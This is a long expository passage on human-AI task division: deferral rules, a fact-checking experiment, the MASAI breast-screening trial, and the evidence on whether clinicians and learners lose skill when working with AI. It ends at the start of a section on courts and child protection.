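However an aid presents its advice, a person still has to judge when to follow it. A hospital can rely less on that judgment by letting the AI decide some cases alone and having a doctor decide the rest. Researchers use the term "deferral" for a rule that divides cases this way.

### What a deferral rule has to know

The basic rule is to send a case to the doctor when she is more likely than the AI to get it right. Her time also has a cost. Let h be her chance of being right about a particular case, a the AI's chance, and k the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies using her time. The hospital should send her the case when

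h − a > k.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that the best policy has this form for any given AI and any given share of cases that people can take. The rule depends on the difference between h and a, so a hospital needs a good estimate of both. Many systems use only the AI's confidence and send people the cases where it is least confident. The invented example below shows how that can go wrong.

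| Cases | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|
| 700 clear images | 97% | 94% |
| 200 blurred images | 65% | 60% |
| 100 images taken after surgery | 75% | 90% |

The AI alone gets 884 of the 1,000 cases right. If the doctor has time for 200 cases and the hospital sends her those with the lowest AI confidence, she gets the blurred images. These are even harder for her than for the AI, so the number of correct cases falls to 874. If the hospital sends her only the images taken after surgery, the number rises to 899 and she does half the work.

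Some wrong assignments do more harm than others. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies the same problem with two models instead of a model and a person, and shows that the loss from a wrong assignment is proportional to the difference between the two models' chances of error. In the example, giving the doctor a blurred image lowers accuracy on that image by 5 percentage points, while giving the AI an image taken after surgery lowers it by 15. A hospital can therefore accept rough estimates for cases where the doctor and the AI are about equally good.

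The doctor's accuracy is usually harder to estimate than the AI's, because developers can run an AI on every past image but the doctor has read only some of them. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to learn from such a sample of an expert's decisions. The method trains a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "rejector", which chooses whether the classifier or the expert should give it. Training the two together can help because an AI built to handle every case may not be the best at handling only some of them.

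Once the system is running, it can also lose the information it needs to correct itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a setting in which the truth becomes known only after a person reviews a case, so the cases that the AI decides alone provide no information about its errors. The paper also lets the cost of a review, k, rise when reviewers are busy, so a case worth reviewing when the queue is short may not be worth reviewing when it is long.

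A more basic difficulty is that h isn't fixed. A doctor who knows that the AI handles the easy cases may expect more disease in the rest, and one who sees that the AI is confident may look less carefully.

### An experiment with fact-checkers

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) propose a way to divide cases that allows for such reactions. They measure a single function, V(x), the share of cases that people get right when a calibrated AI tells them the probability of "true" is x. An AI that decides alone picks the more likely answer, so it is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. If V(x) is higher than that, a person should decide after seeing the AI's assessment, and if it is lower, the AI should decide.

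They tested this on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. GPT-4o, working without internet access, gave each one a probability of being true. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements after seeing GPT-4o's probabilities. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o alone.

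These averages were nearly equal, but the results differed greatly between cases. When the AI's assessment was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When its assessment was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI. The best policy was therefore to let people decide the cases between 33% and 69% and leave the rest to the AI.

V can also predict the results of policies that nobody has tried. Suppose the AI tells people only that a statement belongs to a group in which 57% of the statements are true. If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they hear, and not on its wording or how the AI arrived at it, they should be right V(0.57) = 64% of the time. In the second stage, the researchers tested five policies on new participants, who each judged 40 statements.

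| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, otherwise people | AI's assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | No assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result, and the policies that let the AI decide the cases it was confident about did best. The two largest misses, in the third and last rows, were bigger than chance would readily explain. The miss in the last row is probably because people also found the statements the AI was confident about easier to judge, so their accuracy depended on more than the probability they were told.

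Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessments of the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. An assessment between 33% and 69% gives little information, and people's accuracy barely changed across that range. People were also quicker without the assessments, averaging about 16 seconds per statement (counting automated statements as zero), compared with 20 seconds when they saw the assessments and 45 when they decided every statement with the AI's help.

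Combining people's opinions with the AI's would not have helped much either. The researchers estimated that the best statistical combination would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best division of cases between people and the AI.

When people had to decide every case, assistance improved their performance by 3.5 points. The full assessment was the most informative display, but one with three levels did just as well. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had considered that vaguer advice might work better, because people who see a confident assessment may stop making an effort. Participants did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was most unsure. Unlike in an earlier study they cite, however, the loss of effort did not outweigh the value of the information.

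### Too much confidence in one's own evidence

Participants' main error was putting too much weight on what they had found or remembered themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They did not greatly undervalue the AI's assessments, though they would have done better to follow it more often.

The fact-checkers weighed evidence differently from the radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment, which two of the same researchers helped to run. The radiologists gave their own evidence roughly the right weight and the AI's far too little. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8, where 1 is correct. If a fact-checker's own evidence justified a probability of 75% and the AI was neutral, a weight of 1.6 would lead her to estimate 85%. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points,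 while correcting the underweighting of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. They did not test this, and they had not planned the analysis of overconfidence in advance. If they are right, the two groups need different remedies. Telling these fact-checkers how accurate the AI is would change little, but feedback on their own mistakes might help.

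### What happens when the AI improves

Because V describes people rather than a particular AI, the researchers could estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, without rerunning the experiment. They ran Sol with web search on 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
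| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and GPT-4o gained more than 2 points over full automation. With Sol, people would still get about one case in seven, but the gain would be less than half a point because people are only slightly better than Sol on most of those cases. Having people make every decision was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but it would be 3.4 points worse with Sol.

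These predictions assume that people would respond to a 90% from Sol exactly as they did to a 90% from GPT-4o. The true figures may be even less favourable to people. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers. If that small sample is typical, Sol's real error rate is nearer 5% than 14%.

The method should transfer to hospitals more easily than the numbers. A hospital that already shows doctors a calibrated probability could estimate V from its own records. But the participants were amateurs, and their judgments were only weakly related to the AI's once the truth of the statement was taken into account. A radiologist and an AI who read the same image share much more evidence, so the assumption behind V is less likely to hold. A doctor may also know things about the patient that the image doesn't show.

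### MASAI

The largest test of dividing cases in medicine is MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That implies an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a saving of 45%, close to the 44% reduction in reading load the trial measured. Sánchez points out that MASAI's three main analyses cover different populations and outcomes. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) attributes the 44% figure to the interim safety analysis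 of the first 80,033 women.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
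| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the first row as 12% fewer, 82 instead of 93. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

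The rise in sensitivity is better established, but it came mostly from extra detections at screening. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the other (338 versus 262), while interval cancers fell by only 11. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have appeared at the next screening or later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have done harm. The next screening round should help to tell the two kinds apart, because early detection now should leave fewer cancers to find then.

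### What the trial cannot separate

In the MASAI trial, the AI group differed from the control group both in how many radiologists read each mammogram and in what they saw on the screen, so the trial can't show how much of the result came from the sorting and how much from the marks. Separating the two effects would take at least two more groups, one with sorting but no marks and one with marks but two readers for every mammogram.

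For GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues also simulated a workflow that replaced some second readings with the AI's and left out the extra review of its alerts. This workflow cut readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2% and still caught every cancer that routine screening had found. It could not find additional cancers because it only removed readings. A Korean study summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* tested AI support without sorting. Single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the support and 5.01 without it. The simplest interpretation is that sorting produced MASAI's saving in labour and the marks produced much of its gain in detection. This is a guess, because a high risk score could also have made radiologists more alert.

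The distinction matters mainly to a health service that wants to adopt only part of the MASAI workflow. A service that kept the sorting but hid the marks, for instance to protect its readers from automation bias, could not assume that it would find as many cancers as it would with the full workflow.

### The case for separate roles

In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol recommended something close to hiding the AI's opinion. They argue that radiologists who read alongside an AI neither ignore it nor use it well, and that the two should have separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, describes three arrangements. The AI can prepare the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, before the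 radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can interpret the scan first, and the AI can then draft the report. Or the hospital can allocate whole cases to the AI, to a radiologist or to both.

Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that the editorial favours dividing cases between AI and people. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that "cases should be routed based on their characteristics." The AI might clear normal scans, its risk score might determine how many readers review each scan, or cases might be divided by complexity.

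The fact-checking experiment supports this view, since the AI's advice added almost nothing once the AI had handled its high-confidence cases. MASAI supports it less directly, because the AI's risk scores set the number of readers but those readers also saw the AI's marks, so the roles overlapped. The evidence against working together is mixed. In PRAIM, alerts that appeared after a radiologist had cleared a mammogram led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and a strict separation of roles would have ruled out those alerts.

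The NHS evaluation of Google's mammography system suggests one way to divide cases, by whether the woman has been screened before. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared the system with the original readers of 115,973 mammograms, using 39 months of follow-up. The AI found more of the cancers than the first reader did (54.1% compared with 43.7%) and cleared slightly fewer of the healthy women (94.3% compared with 95.2%). But among women attending for the first time, it recalled 7.1%, compared with the first reader's 11.8%, and found at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, whose earlier images the radiologists could use for comparison, it recalled more than the human readers did. A deferral rule could use this difference because a service knows a woman's screening history before anyone reads her mammogram.

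### Cancers that nobody looks for

The most serious objection to letting an AI clear cases alone is that no one catches its mistakes. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) estimated how many mistakes there would be. They applied an open-source risk model called Mirai to 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre, 864 of them from women with cancer, and calculated what would have happened if no one had read the mammograms below a given score.

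| | Cautious threshold | Bolder threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms cleared unread | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| False recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

Only the third row counts as a loss, since radiologists had missed the other cancers too. At the cautious threshold, the service would avoid about 81 false recalls for each cancer it lost. Moving to the bolder threshold would avoid only about 30 more for each further cancer lost. For someone who considers missing one cancer as bad as 50 false recalls, the cautious threshold is an improvement, but moving to the bolder one would do more harm than good. This comparison leaves out the radiologists' time.

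Radiologists might also use the time they save to find cancers they would otherwise have missed. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that finding 30% of these cancers in the remaining cases, an assumption chosen for illustration, would fully offset the loss at the cautious threshold but leave 121 additional missed cancers at the bolder one.

A better AI would miss fewer cancers while reducing human reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian estimate, also based on past examinations, that a commercial system would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The corresponding share of missed cancers for Mirai, at its more aggressive threshold, was about 20%.

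### Readers who see a different mix of cases

Both estimates start from decisions that radiologists made on an ordinary mix of cases. Sorting changes that mix, and may change the decisions. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. In the original screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The three in the study caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it.

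Some of the difference may have arisen because the new readers lacked the patient information that the original readers had, or simply because they were different people. Sorting would also raise the proportion of women with cancer on the radiologists' list much less than this. At Mirai's more aggressive threshold, 2.2% of the women left for radiologists had cancer, compared with 0.76% of all women. Still, even a small fall in specificity would mean many more recalls.

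If readers become more suspicious when cancer is common, they may become less suspicious in the low-risk pile, where cancer is rarer than usual and the AI has already called each case low-risk. In PRAIM, radiologists may have missed about 16 cancers among the examinations the AI tagged as normal. Long sessions add to the risk of missed cancers. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* describes the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting targets the longer they watch for them. The decline is steepest when images come quickly and the targets are hard to distinguish from the background, as in screening.

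Simulations leave all this out. The MASAI trial could not separate the effects of its components, but that helps here because its results include whatever the sorting did to readers' attention. If the single readers of low-risk mammograms became careless, the harm was too small to cancel the trial's overall gain in sensitivity.

### When the data change

A division of cases that works at first may stop working. In the second part of the NHS evaluation, Google's system ran at 12 screening sites in London without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set its threshold for recall using mammograms from about 2016, but the new ones dated from 2023 and 2024. In the first two weeks or so, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers reset the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7%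 and 10%.

The AI ranked the women by risk as well as it had before. Only the threshold was wrong, but a system that divides cases between the AI and people depends on its threshold. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

The researchers noticed the problem because recall rates are available immediately. If the AI had instead begun to miss more cancers while recalling the usual number of women, interval cancers would have revealed the problem over the following three years. Regular recalibration would reduce the risk, but a service may not be able to do it. In GEMINI, the AI's maker advised recalibrating the system before the study began, but the hospital could not because of time and governance constraints. A service also needs people to read the images that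 the software can't handle, about a tenth of those it received in GEMINI.

### Who answers for a cleared case?

A radiologist who misses a cancer while using an AI has still made the decision herself, but it is unclear who is responsible for the decision when an AI clears a mammogram that nobody reads. Manoj Tanwar and Sandeep Bodduluri of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage*, raise this problem even for software that only reorders the queue, since the doctor, the hospital and the vendor could each be responsible for a delay. Rajpurkar and Topol propose that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use. Certification could show that a system is accurate enough to clear scans, but it would not settle who compensates a woman if the system misses her cancer.

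In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so no case went to the AI alone. Under that rule, a service with double reading can remove at most half of its first and second readings. In the United States, where single reading is usual, services could remove none.

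## Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

A hospital that still has a radiologist read every mammogram, as MASAI did, relies on her to see what the AI misses. If working with the AI weakens that ability, her review adds less, and the hospital may not find out until the AI fails. Apparent deskilling can have three causes. People may lose a skill they once had, never acquire it because they trained with AI, or keep it but try less hard.

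| Cause | Unaided result when the person tries hard | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Worse than her own earlier results | Renewed practice |
| Skill never acquired | Worse than similar people who trained without AI | Training |
| Less effort | As good as before | A reason to concentrate |

To tell these apart, researchers would have to test people without AI before they start using it, during the period when they use it, and some time after they stop, and compare them with similar people who never used it. Some of the tests would need to give people a strong reason to do their best. Measuring effort, for example by time spent or eye movements, would also help. Usage records can't replace these tests because they show what people do with AI, not what they can do alone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, proposes linking those records, with users'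 consent, to independent tests, and running experiments that vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's skill is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer.

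Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre, when the endoscopists were still getting used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

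The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms barely changed the estimate. On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%.

This before-and-after design compares endoscopists with themselves, so differences in talent can't explain the fall, but other changes that winter might. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done both with and without AI. Busier endoscopists may have searched more quickly. The researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the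 searching happens.

The two groups of patients may also have differed. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower detection, but included more men, which would raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Sánchez suggests the season as another possible explanation. In a specialist's commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that it is unclear whether the trial's allocation by date covered everyone in the later unaided group.

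The detection rate with AI makes these explanations more plausible. In a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Yet the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI than without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI. A loss of skill could also have lowered both, but only if the AI failed to make up for it.

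The fall was also very uneven. Detection rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. By these counts, the women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they started highest. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because ordinary months tend to follow unusually good ones.

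Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which describes reduced effort more than reduced ability. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy did not change.

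### Japan and Norway

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched on their characteristics. In rooms without AI, endoscopists who started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% improved over the three years, and those who started lower showed no significant change.

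*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the study involved only one centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial also attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish paper does not show this, and all the endoscopists in it were experienced. Doctors may also improve over three years anyway, so steady or rising results don't rule out that they would have improved more without AI.

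*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, draws a less comforting conclusion from the same Japanese data. Endoscopists without AI found significantly more adenomas larger than 5 millimetres, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, than those with it. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That would be a distraction while the AI is on, not a loss of skill. Invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the twofold difference may mean that more patients with cancer happened to be examined in the rooms without AI. Still, the letter raises a fair doubt about the detection rate, which both studies used as their measure. A high rate has been a sign of careful searching, but it may stop being one if software finds many of the smallest adenomas.

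The closest study to a replication is a Norwegian trial with a more informative design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

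| Endoscopists | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their apparent improvement after the AI was removed disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which endoscopists did the examinations. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate, 31% lower, is outside that range.

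The trial has weaknesses as a test of deskilling. The less experienced group had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of its seven members did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The experienced group did no better with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, which would make them unlikely to become dependent on it.

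Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary, since the endoscopists there were still using AI on other days. A temporary effect would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. The two results would also be consistent with AI having done no harm in Poland. Together, the studies make a lasting loss of skill after a few months' use look unlikely for experienced endoscopists, but they don't show what happens after ten years.

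### People who are still learning

For trainees, the greater danger is never learning the skill. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling" and argues that trainees need to struggle with difficult cases, make mistakes and find out why they were wrong.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the average score was 50% in the AI group and 67% in the other group. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

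The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to supervise an AI that writes code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. Within the AI group, the 12 people who relied on the assistant to write or repair their code averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another 12 asked it for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their subgroups averaged 65% or more. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were more eager to learn.

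Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), a separate team from Liu, Han and colleagues, looked at effort more directly in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In three randomised experiments, 1,222 online participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that gave correct answers on request, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalised for wrong answers.

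| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but those in the other group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. When the team repeated the experiment and excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

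People are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so these results reflect missed practice or less effort. Skipping explains at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even assuming participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest could come from less careful work or from having practised less.

In the repeated experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had it, although both had worked alone. Evidently the kind of person who declines help does better, and the kind who asks for answers may likewise do worse, even though their pretest scores were similar. The results therefore don't show that hints are harmless. Liu and colleagues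 tested everyone immediately, so the effect might also fade within hours.

### Radiology trainees

Studies of radiology trainees have been more encouraging, partly because many of them measure how well trainees perform with AI rather than how well they perform without it afterwards. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight trainees at an Italian hospital scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. They read 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with AI always visible. Their errors fell as AI support increased, and their agreement with one another rose by 22%. They also resisted the AI's suggestions when it was badly wrong. These results show augmentation, meaning better performance while using AI, but the researchers did not test whether the trainees could score X-rays better by themselves afterwards.

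Other experiments used AI as a teacher. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a randomised study of 12 trainees learning to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, the group that learned with AI scored 52 on average, the group taught by an expert scored 54, and the group that studied alone scored 38. With only four people in each group, the comparison with expert teaching is very imprecise, but the advantage over studying alone is large.

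The amount of practice may matter. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, another review, reports that medical students who trained with AI on 100 cases became better at identifying hip fractures, while a trial with 15 chest X-rays found no significant difference. The chest X-ray AI was also less accurate, since it had to detect many conditions instead of one.

In the randomised study *Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities*, learners of heart ultrasound averaged 13.4 out of 25 after training with AI and 15.8 after traditional teaching. Three months later the averages were 13.2 and 14.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI training as no worse if scores were less than 5 points lower, which is a generous margin on a 25-point scale.

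These results are consistent with the programming experiment. A trainee who commits to an answer and then compares it with the AI's gets practice and a correction, both of which a programmer misses by pasting in a finished solution.

### Ways to keep a skill in practice

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." Of the many proposals, the most common is to schedule work with the AI switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends such periods in routine work or simulation, along with separate audits of performance with and without AI. In the same correspondence, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend AI-free sessions for trainees.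 In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

Nobody has compared doctors who have scheduled unaided sessions with doctors who don't, but the colonoscopy studies come close to testing such sessions. In Poland, the AI was off for 47% of the colonoscopies in the later period, and detection was low in those procedures. If AI caused that decline, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent it. In Japan, where half the rooms had no AI, unaided detection held up. Unaided days may need something more to be useful practice, such as a target or feedback.

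Wu recommends that trainees answer before they see the AI's opinion. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis on finding lung nodules in CT scans, describes this order as a way to preserve skill. That claim is plausible but isn't based on measurements. In the meta-analysis, reading the scan first and then checking the AI's marks added an average of 78 seconds per case, though the estimate was imprecise enough that there may have been no increase.

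The practice is less useful if people stop trying because they know the AI will help. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. The weak first answers in the nephrology trial may have had the same cause. Recording and scoring first answers might encourage people to keep trying, but this would need testing.

The reasons for giving people feedback on outcomes are stronger than the evidence that it preserves their skill. An endoscopist receives a laboratory report on each polyp she removes but hears nothing about the ones she overlooked, so she may not notice a decline in her skill even if she practices without AI. Wu suggests that AI could look through thousands of a trainee's past readings for patterns in her mistakes, which no human supervisor has time to do. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the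 few experiments with feedback had better results, but they measured performance with AI, so they don't show whether feedback preserves the ability to work without it.

Wu also wants trainees to discuss cases in which the AI was wrong. Savardi and colleagues observed how trainees responded to such errors but did not test whether discussing them helps.

The design with the best experimental support is an assistant that guides people instead of giving them answers. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A tutoring version that gave more structured help reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Hospitals could try this with trainees, for example by having the software point to a region of a scan without naming the abnormality. This approach is less suitable for experienced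 clinicians with many patients to see, because they need the answer.

### When is it safe to let a skill go?

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Wu points out that CT and MRI made some skills in reading conventional X-rays less important, and few people regret it. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call it "skill reallocation" when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps could focus more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They consider this reallocation harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable, degraded or misleading.

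Losing a skill is acceptable only if working with AI brings some gain in return. The Polish study showed no sign of a gain, since detection with AI was no higher than it had been before the AI was introduced. Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which students need to understand before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can handle them.

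If the aid does help, occasional breakdowns alone are a weak argument against relying on it. In the earlier example, a radiologist gets 80 cases in 100 right alone and 90 with the software, but only 74 alone after two years of using it. The hospital gains 10 correct answers per 100 cases when the software works and loses 6 when it doesn't, so it would get fewer cases right overall only if the software were down more than five-eighths of the time. But a higher average doesn't help patients who come in when the software is down, or a hospital without AI that hires this radiologist.

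A failure that nobody notices is more dangerous. If the AI is right with probability a, a fall in the share of its errors that the clinician corrects lowers the pair's accuracy by (1 − a) times the size of the fall, so the same loss of skill does more harm when the AI is less accurate. For example, if her correction rate drops from 50% to 20% while the AI is right 95% of the time, the pair makes 15 more errors per 1,000 cases, few enough to escape attention. If a new scanner or a software update then cuts the AI's accuracy to 70%, the same drop in her correction rate adds 90 errors per 1,000 cases.

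A skill is therefore safe to give up only if the aid is always available where people need it and someone can still detect its failures. Not every clinician has to be able to do this, since a few who regularly work unaided, or an audit of outcomes, could reveal that the AI has become less accurate overall. But they would usually discover this after the AI had already made mistakes, and only the clinician examining a patient can catch a mistake during the examination.

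## Do the findings hold in courts and child protection?

In a randomised trial in a Wisconsin court, a decision aid made no detectable difference to crime or missed court dates, but a trial in child protection suggests that an aid can protect children from serious injury. Aids are harder to evaluate in both fields than in medical imaging.

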